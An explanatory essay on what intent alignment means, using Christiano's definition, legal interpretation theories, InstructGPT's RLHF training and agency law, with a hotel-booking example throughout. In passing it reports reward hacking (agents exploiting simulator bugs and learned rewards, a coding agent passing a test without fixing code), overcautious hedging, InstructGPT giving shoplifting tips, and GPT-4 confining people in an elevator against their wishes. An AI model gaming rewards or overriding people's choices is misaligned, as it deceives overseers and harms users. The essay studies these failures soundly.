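# Intent alignment: should an AI do what it is told or what its principal means?

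## Christiano's definition and the legal terms for judging it

An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants it to do. The principal is the person or organization the AI acts for, such as someone using a chatbot or a company that runs the chatbot on its website. Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI alignment at OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center, proposed this definition in 2018. "Alignment" generally means getting AI systems to behave as people want, and Christiano's version is one of several that researchers use.

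Christiano's definition sounds like common sense, and its details don't matter for most requests. They matter when a principal's words and wishes differ. Judges have faced the same problem for centuries, because they have to apply laws to cases that the lawmakers never thought about. The terms judges use to argue about these cases are useful for working out what "wants" means in the definition.

### One booking, three readings

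Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, imagines a user who tells ChatGPT to "book a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana," for 30 May 2027. The highest-rated hotel with a vacancy charges $1,000, because Speedway is hosting the Indianapolis 500 motor race that day. An equally well-rated hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis costs much less.

On a literal reading, the assistant should pay the $1,000. The user named Speedway, not Indianapolis, and asked for the best hotel without setting a price limit.

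The words of the request don't settle what this particular user had in mind. As Boeglin points out, it matters whether the user is going to the race, and whether they would gladly pay to stay away from crowds of racing fans. If the user is going to a cousin's wedding in Speedway, has never heard of the race and would balk at the bill, the room in Indianapolis is the right one. The user may also have had no intention either way, having never imagined that a room in Speedway could cost so much.

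The evident purpose of an instruction is what a reasonable person would want from giving it in these circumstances. Someone who asks for a room in a small town with a famous racetrack on race day is probably going to the race, and race-goers expect race-day prices. An assistant that followed the evident purpose would therefore book the $1,000 room even for the wedding guest, whose real wishes it would get wrong. The purpose can also conflict with the words. If the Speedway hotel were on the far side of town from the track and the Indianapolis hotel a short walk from it, an assistant that followed the purpose would book in Indianapolis, while one that followed the words would not.

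### Letter, intention and purpose in the law

The best-known American example of the problem is *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1892. In 1885 Congress had made it illegal to pay for, or in any way encourage, the migration of a foreigner who had already contracted to perform "labor or service of any kind" in the United States. In 1887 a New York church hired E. Walpole Warren, who was living in England, as its rector, and he moved to New York for the job. The government sued the church for the penalty and won in the lower court.

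Justice Brewer, writing for the Supreme Court, conceded that the contract fell within the letter of the Act. A rector serves a church for pay, the phrase "of any kind" is very broad, and Congress had made exceptions for actors, lecturers, singers and domestic servants but not for clergy. The Court still ruled for the church. Brewer held that a statute might not cover conduct within its letter if that conduct was "not within its spirit, nor within the intention of its makers". He cited older rulings to the same effect, including one that a law against breaking out of prison does not apply to a prisoner who escapes because the prison is on fire.

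Brewer's several kinds of evidence did not all show the same thing. Large employers had been bringing in unskilled workers under contract at low wages, which lowered pay for everyone else in those trades, and no one had complained to Congress about a surplus of clergymen. These facts are evidence of purpose, meaning what a sensible legislator facing that problem would have been trying to stop. The Senate committee's report on the bill comes closer to a record of what particular legislators had in mind. The committee would have preferred the words "manual labor" and "manual service", but it left the bill alone because it feared running out of time in the session and trusted that readers would take the wider words in the narrower sense. This helps the church, but it also creates a difficulty, because the committee saw that the words were too broad and Congress enacted them anyway. Brewer's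 last argument, that no American legislature could have meant to act against religion because "this is a religious people", relies very little on the history of this particular Act.

Three theories of interpretation treat this evidence differently. Textualism holds that a legal text means what its words would convey to a reasonable reader in context, whatever its drafters hoped to achieve. On that view the church loses, more or less because of what Brewer himself conceded. *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023), a guide written for Congress, describes textualists as asking what a reasonable English speaker would convey with the disputed words. They are not literalists, because they also consider a law's purpose where it is evident from the text. But they refuse to speculate about purposes from outside the text, according to the definition that *A Guide to Reading, Interpreting and Applying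 Statutes* (Clark and Connolly, 2026) takes from Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner.

Intentionalism is the view that a text means what its actual authors had in mind. An intentionalist wants to know what the people who voted for the 1885 Act thought they were voting for, so the Senate report is Brewer's most valuable evidence. Clark and Connolly list committee reports among the sources intentionalists consider most authoritative.

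Purposivism is the view that a reader should interpret a text to serve the purpose a reasonable author would have had. Brannon quotes Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, two purposivists of the mid-20th century, who told judges to presume a legislature of "reasonable men pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably" unless the text unmistakably showed the contrary. Purposivists turned to an imaginary author because there is often no actual intention to find. Congress has hundreds of members with different aims, and most of them never considered the exact case in front of the judge.

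Textualists also rely on an imaginary person, which can make the two camps hard to tell apart. In *Are We All Textualists Now?*, a lecture published in 2026, the federal judge Kovner borrows a test from the legal scholar John Manning. The textualist asks how a reasonable person would use the language, while the purposivist asks how a reasonable person would deal with the problem the law was meant to fix.

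Kovner also notes that Scalia and others took *Holy Trinity* as the model of purposivism. That description fits Brewer's argument about cheap labour, but Brewer ran "spirit" and "intention" together in one sentence, and lawyers still do so. Clark and Connolly discuss purpose as part of intentionalism. Brannon observes that courts use "intent" and "purpose" interchangeably, while academics often keep "intent" for what the legislature actually meant and "purpose" for the objective aim that a judge constructs. The academic usage is better for thinking about AI. The wedding guest actually intends to avoid a $1,000 bill, and an assistant can miss that intention completely while serving the purpose that any reasonable person would have read into the request.

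### Trying to do what the principal wants

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H (the principal), when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. He defines the alignment problem as building powerful AIs that are aligned with their operators.

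The important word is "trying". Christiano uses "alignment" to describe the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant who learned everything about H would make fewer mistakes and be a better assistant, but would be no more aligned than before. Some minimum of ability is still necessary, because it may be meaningless to ask whether a system is aligned with H if it can't recognise H or communicate with H.

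Philosophers distinguish two readings of a phrase like "trying to do what H wants". On the *de re* reading, A is aiming at the particular thing that H in fact wants. On the *de dicto* reading, A is aiming at whatever H wants, under that description, and may be wrong about what it is. Christiano's example is an assistant who believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, when H really prefers oranges. The assistant is not trying to do what H wants *de re*, because it is after apples, but it is *de dicto*, because it is buying them only in order to do what H wants. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, and so counts the assistant as aligned. By the same reasoning, an assistant that books the $1,000 room for the wedding guest because it honestly believes the guest is going to the races is aligned too.

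An AI that is aligned in this sense can still make many kinds of error. It can misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee one and not realise that H would mind. It can even build a second AI that is not aligned while trying to build one that is. That last error could be disastrous, so proving that an AI was aligned in Christiano's sense would not prove that it was safe to use.

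Asking is one way to avoid such errors, and the definition covers it because H also has preferences about how often to be asked. An aligned assistant decides whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how sure it is of its current guess, and how annoying the question would be. It can still misjudge this, for instance by staying quiet when H would have welcomed the question. The American law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is stricter. Boeglin cites the rule that an agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it before getting clarification. ChatGPT's agent was similarly cautious when OpenAI released it in 2025, asking permission before any consequential action. Boeglin thinks this is wise for an early product but unworkable in the long run, because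 the user will not always be available and an assistant that keeps checking is not much use.

Christiano describes his definition as "extremely imprecise". One difficulty is that nobody quite knows how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to a machine. He thinks it is a mistake to say that an AI is trying to do whatever its training rewarded, and offers humans as a counterexample. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that a human has an incentive to maximise it.

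Christiano concedes that the phrase "what H wants" is even more problematic. Making it clear enough to guide an AI's behaviour is part of the alignment problem, and without more clarity nobody will be able to build an AI that fits the definition. This seems slightly at odds with Christiano's other claim, that alignment excludes the problem of figuring out which thing is right, but the two are consistent if we separate what "wants" means from what H wants in a particular case. Researchers have to decide what counts as H wanting something (a passing wish, a settled plan, or what H would say after a week's thought) before they can build an AI that aims at it. The AI then has to find out whether H wants apples, and it may get this wrong.

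In legal terms, the definition gives the AI an intentionalist target: what counts is what H in particular wants, even if a reasonable person in H's place would have wanted something else. But the AI has no direct access to H's mind, so it must infer what H wants from the instruction, some knowledge of H, and general knowledge of what people usually want when they make such requests. When it knows little about H, it has to rely on the general knowledge, and it will reason much like a purposivist judge, working out a sensible aim for the request and serving that. The judge treats that aim as the meaning of the law, but for the AI it is only a guess about what H wants. H can correct the guess, whereas the Congress of 1885 could not correct Justice Brewer.

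### The dispute over the word

In the 2018 post, Christiano describes the problem as formerly part of "the AI control problem", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that also covers measures like locking an AI in a secure box so that its wishes make no difference. By 2021, in an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano was using the more specific name "intent alignment". This name is easy to misread because the intent is the AI's, whereas the intention in "intentionalism" is that of the person who wrote the text.

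Christiano kept the definition narrow to isolate the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing, which he thought was urgent. A broader definition would include problems such as understanding what humans want or "solving philosophy", which seemed much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. A commenter on the post argued that an AI that means well but makes mistakes is much less likely to cause human extinction than one that competently pursues something else. The usual alternative was to write down exactly what people want and build a machine to optimise for it, but even a slight error in the description could end very badly. It is also easy to imagine a person who sincerely wants to help, while nobody knows how to derive the best possible behaviour for someone else's goals.

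Participants in a later forum discussion laid out other possible meanings of "aligned." An aligned AI might be one that intends to do what its principal wants it to do, or one that actually does it. Either definition could instead refer to the principal's deeper goals.

| | What the principal wants the AI to do | The principal's deeper goals |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI intends it** | Intent alignment, as Christiano defines it | The AI sets out to further the principal's goals, whether or not the principal wants it to |
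| **The AI achieves it** | The AI does the task as the principal wanted | The AI brings about what the principal ultimately cares about |

The two columns differ more than they seem to. One participant gave the example of an employer who cares a great deal that their parents are well looked after but does not want an employee to go and look after them. In the hotel case, an assistant working for the user's deeper goals might notice that the user is saving for a house and decline to book anything near a racetrack. Another participant thought that the right-hand column was only a special case of the left, in which the principal wants the AI to work out their true goals and pursue those. That seems right when the principal does want this, but the employer in the example does not.

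The sharpest objection in the comments on Christiano's post was that the narrow definition leaves out some crucial and urgent problems, such as helping people to understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs, and so makes them look like mere matters of competence. To the critic, even using "alignment" in Christiano's sense felt like agreeing with Christiano about what mattered most. The critic added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older research group, had earlier used the word more broadly, for the whole task of making sure that advanced AI has good outcomes.

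Christiano conceded that it was bad to use a definition to push research up or down the list, and that the post should not have called the other problems less urgent. Christiano also agreed that it was not obvious that alignment in the narrow sense deserved priority over them. But Christiano kept the category because the problems are different in kind, and people who disagree about their importance need to be able to discuss them separately. The broad definition also seemed too inclusive to Christiano, because if alignment is whatever makes the outcome good, then making an AI better at predicting the world counts as alignment research. On the question of who used the word first, Christiano read the institute's early writings as close to the narrow sense. The reply makes a convincing case that the category is useful, but a weaker case that only this category should be called "alignment", a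 choice Christiano admitted was "a bit loaded".

Another critic doubted that the category had a clear boundary. Some AI systems infer a person's goals by watching what the person does. If such a system starts from bad assumptions about human behaviour, it may infer goals unrelated to the person's real ones and pursue them skilfully. On the *de dicto* reading, it is still trying to do what the person wants. The critic asked when a system is no longer just wrong about what someone wants but is pursuing something unrelated. The question does not come up in the apples and oranges example because the two are so similar, and Christiano's post gives no test for cases where it does.

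Researchers have not settled on one meaning since. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, identify at least three ideals that people call alignment: reliability at the tasks people set, good effects on society, and the avoidance of a takeover by AI. They argue that work towards one can set back another. For example, training a model to make fewer factual errors improves reliability, but some people who fear a takeover would rather not make models more competent without other safeguards. Under the reliability ideal, an AI is misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the best possible output, so the assistant that comes home with apples is misaligned, however good its motives. Jha and colleagues place OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the best-known attempt to train a language model to follow its users' intentions, under this ideal.

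## How the user's intention became a training target

InstructGPT put into practice a plan that researchers, mostly at DeepMind, had published four years earlier. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". The user is the principal, and an agent is any AI that acts in an environment, such as a video game or an email account. Their standard applies to the agent's behaviour, whereas Christiano's definition is about motives.

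### Learning the reward instead of writing it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with numerical rewards, and behaviour that earns more reward becomes more common. A game's score can serve as the reward, but for tasks like answering emails or running a business, somebody has to write a rule for awarding points, and the rule usually leaves something out. Some agents have earned high rewards by exploiting bugs in their training simulator. Ordinary measures of quality have the same weakness. Engineers often grade machine translation with an automatic score called BLEU, but Leike and colleagues warn that training systems directly on such scores produces degenerate results.

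Banning every behaviour the programmer failed to foresee would also ban useful ones. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that no human would have recommended, and the move turned the game in its favour. An exploited bug is just as unexpected as a brilliant move, but differs from it because the user did not want it.

Leike and colleagues therefore proposed that the agent should learn its reward from the user, who watches it and gives feedback, for instance by picking the better of two attempts. These judgments are used to train a reward model, which scores the agent's behaviour and so supplies the rewards that train the agent. The user only has to teach what to achieve, and the agent learns separately how to achieve it. This also saves a lot of labour, because an agent may need weeks of play to learn a single Atari game and nobody could comment on every move. When the agent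 misbehaves, researchers can check whether the reward model captured the wrong goal or the agent is bad at pursuing the right one.

The plan rests on two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that most people can work out what others want, and that machine learning does well with concepts nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. The second is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, a reader can tell a good novel from a bad one without being able to write a novel. This assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because judging the answer is as hard as finding it. It holds if the user also asks for an explanation.

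Some outcomes are too long or too technical for a person to judge alone. For these, Leike and colleagues suggested recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help the user judge an agent doing a harder one. Someone training an agent to write fantasy novels would not have to read every draft, because other agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. It was an open question whether small mistakes by the helpers would grow into large ones as the process was repeated on harder tasks.

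A more basic weakness of the plan is that an agent can exploit a learned reward just as it can exploit a written one. In one Atari experiment, researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's reward kept rising while its game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues called this possibly the greatest weakness of their approach, and recommended collecting fresh feedback throughout training so that the user can catch it.

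They also considered only one agent working for one user, and deliberately did not ask whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh one user's preferences against another's, or when an agent should disobey. They thought these questions were obviously important, but claimed that the method would work whatever the answers were, given enough feedback. Anyone who trains a model has to decide whose preferences it should follow, if only by choosing whom to hire to give the feedback.

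### InstructGPT's three steps

OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. When researchers gave GPT-3 a definition of "serendipity" and told it to use the word in a sentence, it produced more definitions, each followed by the same instruction.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) aimed to make GPT-3 act on the user's intention, a goal for which they cited Leike and colleagues. Leike had by then moved to OpenAI and co-led the project, and Christiano was a co-author. Ouyang and colleagues divided intentions into explicit ones, such as having an instruction followed, and implicit ones, such as "staying truthful, and not being biased, toxic, or otherwise harmful". They used reinforcement learning from human feedback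 (RLHF), which trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model. Labelers, who were paid to write or rank answers, provided the feedback.

In step one, labelers wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. In step two, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. In step three, the model from step one answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the model to raise its scores. This step needed no human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues penalised the model for drifting too far from how it had answered after step one, to stop it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

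| Step | Training prompts written by labelers | Training prompts from OpenAI's customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Imitating written answers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| 2. Predicting rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| 3. Raising the reward | 0 | 31,144 |

The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer and returns a single number, r. When a labeler prefers answer a to answer b, the reward model's loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is:

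loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts the difference between the two scores into the reward model's estimated probability that the labeler prefers a. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the pairs.

Suppose the reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.2. If the labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer, the difference is 1, so the reward model gave this choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the labeler prefers the other answer, the difference is −1, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training changes the reward model most where it gave the labeler's choice a low probability.

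The same formula determines what happens when labelers disagree about a request. If three in four would prefer answer a, the reward model minimizes its average loss by scoring a about 1.1 points above b. In step three, the language model then gets a higher reward for answer a, whichever user sends the request. The minority's reading narrows the gap in scores, but a user who shares it will still tend to get the majority's answer.

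### How labelers worked out what users wanted

The labelers were about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI. They could see a customer's prompt, but not who the customer was or where the answer would appear. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

The written instructions for the final evaluations show how labelers were meant to do this. To be helpful, the model should answer the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". It should not assume that "football" means American football, and it should ask for clarification if an instruction is too confusing. It should not invent facts about the user, such as writing that they are busy this week and free next weekend when asked for a polite reply to an email. In borderline cases, labelers were to stand in for the absent user and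 ask themselves which answer they would "rather receive from a customer assistant who is trying to help you".

Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked the better of two answers at random. Ouyang and colleagues considered this agreement quite high for such a complex task, and researchers in an earlier project on summaries had agreed with one another about as often. Some of the disagreement must have been about quality rather than what the user wanted, since labelers marked the intent as unclear in only 7.9% of the test prompts.

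These figures measure how often the labelers agreed with each other, not how often they were right about the user. Forty labelers could all assume that someone asking for the best hotel in Speedway is going to the race, and all be wrong if that person is going to a wedding. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that what a user intended could differ from what a labeler took the prompt to mean, but their main measure also came from labelers, so it could not detect the difference.

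The researchers' own views also shaped the labels. They chose labelers partly for agreeing with their rankings, wrote the instructions, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came from customers OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged all this, writing that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly labelers and researchers, and they did not claim it was the right group.

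### What the training achieved in 2022

The labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions and good answers. They even preferred a small InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising an article, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

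Users also provided some evidence. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models had become the default for paying customers. Later that year, the company reported that customers on average preferred them to the models without this training. A preference for the whole product is weaker evidence than a user confirming that a particular answer was what they wanted, but it suggests that the labelers' guesses were right often enough to be useful.

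Current models are far more capable than InstructGPT, but its mistakes are still instructive because some of them probably came from the labels. When a researcher asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed the factors involved before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused such hedging on simple questions by telling labelers to reward humility about what one knows, an instruction that users never saw.

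### Whose implicit intentions?

Calling truthfulness an implicit intention is reasonable. Someone who asks when a train leaves wants the true time without having to say so. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3, even when it was not instructed to tell the truth.

Harmlessness is harder to describe as part of the user's intention. The labelers' instructions defined it to include avoiding harm to other people, the environment and institutions that human wellbeing depends on. Many users care about these things, but some don't, and a user can want an answer that harms someone else.

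Ouyang and colleagues tested a case where the user's wish was plain. They gave the models the start of a sentence and asked them to continue it in "maximally biased and offensive language". They also ran the test with a request for polite and respectful language, and with no instruction. An automatic tool scored how toxic the continuations were.

| Instruction | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters |
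|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful and much more toxic when told to be offensive, so it had become better at following instructions. With no instruction, the two models scored about the same, so these results give no sign that InstructGPT had learned to treat harmlessness as something users want even when they don't ask for it.

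A person who types that request does not implicitly want harmless text. They may have a good reason to want toxic text, since Ouyang and colleagues note that toxic examples are useful for training software to detect toxicity. InstructGPT also gave tips on shoplifting to someone who asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Ouyang and colleagues called this tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps their models' greatest limitation. But if the aim is to do what the user intends, explicitly and implicitly, it is hard to see what the model got wrong.

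Ouyang and colleagues had labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data. In the final evaluations, labelers usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because, as the researchers wrote of their own priorities, "this is what we really care about". The priorities differed for a practical reason, because teaching a model when to refuse involved design decisions the researchers preferred to leave for later. Still, if harmlessness were part of what each user intended, its weight would depend on the user and the request, not on whether the labels were for training or evaluation.

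"Implicit intentions" therefore seems to be the wrong name for what the labelers were judging. They could not ask the users anything and had instructions to look past a badly worded question, so they attributed to each user what a reasonable user would want. Hart and Sacks told judges to treat legislatures in much the same way.

But their presumption does not hold against unmistakable words, such as a request for maximally offensive language. A purposivist reader would have to concede that the purpose of this request is to get offensive text. Putting harmlessness first in such a case is a decision to limit what users can have, and it can't be justified by what they meant. When OpenAI released the models, it warned that following instructions better could make them easier to misuse, and described reliable refusal as an open research problem.

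### From labelers to written specifications

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) kept the distinction and described implicit intent as "truthfulness, fairness, and safety". OpenAI also conceded that human feedback works only where people can judge the results accurately, and that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. Its main answer was recursive reward modeling. In one experiment, a model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws.

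Developers have since added AI feedback and written rules to the human judgments. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as a mixture of human and AI feedback that judges a model's answers against a list of specifications, typically written by the developer. Some systems also consult the specifications before they answer. The standard that labelers once applied partly by instinct is now more often a written text that someone has to interpret.

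Human judgments still affect the result, as does the choice of who makes them. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) write that reward models now train on millions of these judgments. They compared a reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users with one trained on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. Their method describes in words what each model rewards. The ordinary users' model gave higher scores to confident answers that accepted the user's premise, and scored concrete results highly even if they contained small errors. The experts' model put more weight on accuracy and on following instructions exactly. The two groups had judged different prompts and answers, so not all of the difference comes from who the judges were. Sodhi and colleagues conclude that "human preferences are not automatically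 human intent", since someone may pick the more confident of two answers and still want the correct one.

OpenAI researchers have also begun to train models to have some of the qualities on the old list of implicit intentions, without presenting them as what users intend. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The model did better than a comparable one without this training on 44 of 53 tests of deception, harmful advice and similar failings. It was also harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts, but followed legitimate instructions as well as before. This approach treats truthfulness as a trait the model should show whether or not the user wants the truth. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't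 claim to have picked the right traits, and think that society should decide which values AI systems embody.

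## Should an AI follow the purpose or the words?

InstructGPT's labelers had to imagine what a reasonable user would want, whereas Christiano defined alignment by what one actual person wants. In legal terms, these are two theories of interpretation. Neither Christiano nor the InstructGPT researchers described them that way, so the classification depends on how well their texts fit the legal definitions.

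### Which theory does each approach follow?

Christiano's definition is intentionalist. The usual objection to intentionalism is that a legislature has no single mind to consult, but this mostly doesn't apply here because the principal is typically one person. A user typing a request is much more like a king than a modern legislature. The British judge Sales (2024), who contrasts the two, says that a king acts for simple human purposes and that people understand his words as they would anyone else's.

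The labelers' approach is harder to classify. Their reasonable user resembles Hart and Sacks's reasonable legislators, but Hart and Sacks also warned judges not to give words a meaning they will not bear. OpenAI instead told labelers to look past a badly worded question to the one the user meant to ask, which is an intentionalist aim.

The labelers also used both kinds of evidence that divide textualists from purposivists. In *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?*, Manning (2006) calls the textualist's evidence about how reasonable people use words "semantic context" and the purposivist's evidence about how they solve problems "policy context". A labeler who remembers that "football" may not mean American football is using semantic context. The same labeler uses policy context when deciding that someone who asked for a summary would also want it to be accurate. The labelers were trying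 to work out what an actual user meant, but they knew almost nothing about the user, so they mostly did this the way purposivists do.

Judges also separate the aim of interpretation from the method. Nelson (2005) argues in *What Is Textualism?* that all mainstream interpreters seek the meaning the legislature intended, within certain constraints, and that textualists believe a relatively rule-based approach will get them closer to it. Someone could likewise accept Christiano's definition and still want an AI to stick closely to the words, if that led to fewer or less harmful mistakes.

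### The case for purpose

No instruction covers every case, and a reader who ignores an instruction's purpose will sometimes defeat that purpose. Lawyers have argued for decades about an imaginary law that reads "No vehicles in the park." Brannon asks whether the law keeps out an ambulance coming for an injured visitor, or a Second World War truck that the city wants to put on a pedestal as a memorial. Both are vehicles, but it is hard to believe that anyone who voted for the law wanted to stop the ambulance.

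Requests to an AI usually leave out much more than laws do, because people write them in seconds. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a user who asks for a two-week trip to Bora Bora with "some beach time but also some cool experiences". The user gives no dates, budget or departure airport, so an assistant that considered only the words could book any two weeks at any price. A user who specified everything would have done most of the planning already. An AI can also cheat by complying literally, as when a coding agent told to make a test pass does so without fixing the program.

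The law of agency has long had to deal with incomplete instructions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of the American rules. An agent has "actual authority" to act for a principal when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the agent to do so. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". A driver hired to take a package across the country can therefore buy petrol on the principal's behalf, even if nobody mentioned it.

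The same rule limits what an agent can do. In one of Open Casebook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. The seller, who bullied Paul at school, adds a contract clause that would send any claim about the bullying to arbitration. Adam has authority to sign a contract for the books, but not one that gives up Paul's right to a trial over something unrelated. In a similar real case, a court held that a tax and estate lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement included in a client's hospital admission form. By this reasoning, an assistant booking a hotel could accept the cancellation policy but could not sign the user up for the hotel's credit card.

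Under Section 2.02, an agent that knows what the principal meant should follow that meaning. Otherwise, it should read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context. This rule is intentionalist when the agent knows what the principal meant and close to purposivist when it doesn't. For example, an assistant that knows its user is going to a wedding in Speedway and would be unwilling to pay race-day prices should look for the cheaper room, while one that knows nothing about the user can assume the user is going to the race.

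Section 2.02 is in one way more demanding than Christiano's definition, because it gives an agent no authority to act on a foolish guess about its principal's wishes. Christiano's definition counts an assistant as aligned even if its guess is foolish, as long as it sincerely tries to do what its principal wants.

Respect for a principal's purpose also doesn't permit paternalism. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015) describes an agent as an extension of the principal, not a substitute who decides what would be best for them. The agent must interpret instructions as it reasonably understands the principal would wish when it acts, and the principal can send new instructions at any time. The Restatement also requires agents to comply with all lawful instructions. An agent can therefore use purpose to work out what an instruction means, but it can't ignore an instruction it understands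 just because another course would serve the principal better.

Desai and Riedl warn against applying agency law directly to AI, because software does not respond to incentives and penalties as a human agent does. They instead treat the law as a specification of goals to meet and harms to avoid. Section 2.02 is useful as such a specification even if no court ever treats an AI as a legal agent, because it describes what people expect when they delegate a task.

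### The case for the words

An assistant that follows purposes first has to decide what the purpose is, and there may be several candidates. Kovner gives an example from the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Pulsifer v. United States*. A federal law lets some drug offenders receive less than the usual minimum sentence if the offender "does not have" A, B and C, three kinds of criminal record. It was unclear whether any one of them disqualified an offender, or only all three together.

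The majority chose the stricter reading, partly because it separated serious offenders from less serious ones. The dissenters pointed out that Congress had passed the law as part of a reform to reduce the prison population, which favoured the lenient reading. Each side accused the other of relying on purpose. Both purposes are plausible, so anyone could have reached the result they wanted by choosing the purpose that supported it. Justice Scalia, a textualist, tried to prevent this by requiring judges to find the purpose in the text itself and to describe it as concretely as possible. Even then, he would not let purpose contradict or supplement the text, except to correct an obvious drafting slip.

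An AI that works from purposes has the same freedom. Suppose a user sets a limit of $200 a night and the assistant finds a much nicer hotel for $210. The assistant may reason that the user wants a pleasant holiday and would gladly pay the extra $10. It may be right, but one reason to set a limit is to avoid depending on the assistant's judgment. It is much easier to check whether the assistant spent more than $200 than whether it correctly judged what the user would have wanted.

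Vague instructions can give an AI a dangerous amount of discretion. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to play an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their own safety and released them only after judging that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

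Manning's main argument for following the text is that doing so protects compromises. Legislators who disagree about a goal can still agree to pursue it up to a certain point, which they mark with precise words. If judges change a law's awkward details to fit its overall purpose, legislators can no longer reliably set limits. The $200 limit might also be a compromise, if the user agreed on it with a spouse who wanted to spend $150.

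Another argument for following the words is that they provide a standard fixed in advance. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that this makes intentions easy to reconstruct after the fact. Unless people settle what was intended independently of the outcome, they can call almost any harmful result "unintended" and blame misalignment for it. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If Transformers later did severe harm to society, people judging by consequences could call that AI misaligned in retrospect. Courts avoid this hindsight in negligence cases by asking what a person could have known at the time.

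This is a good objection to judging alignment by results, but a weaker one to following intentions. Großmann accepts intentions as a standard if people fix them beforehand. Christiano's definition depends on what the AI was trying to do, so a bad outcome alone does not make an AI misaligned. Section 2.02 likewise concerns the agent's understanding when it "determines how to act". In practice, it is hard to prove later what the user wanted at the time, and a written instruction is usually the best evidence.

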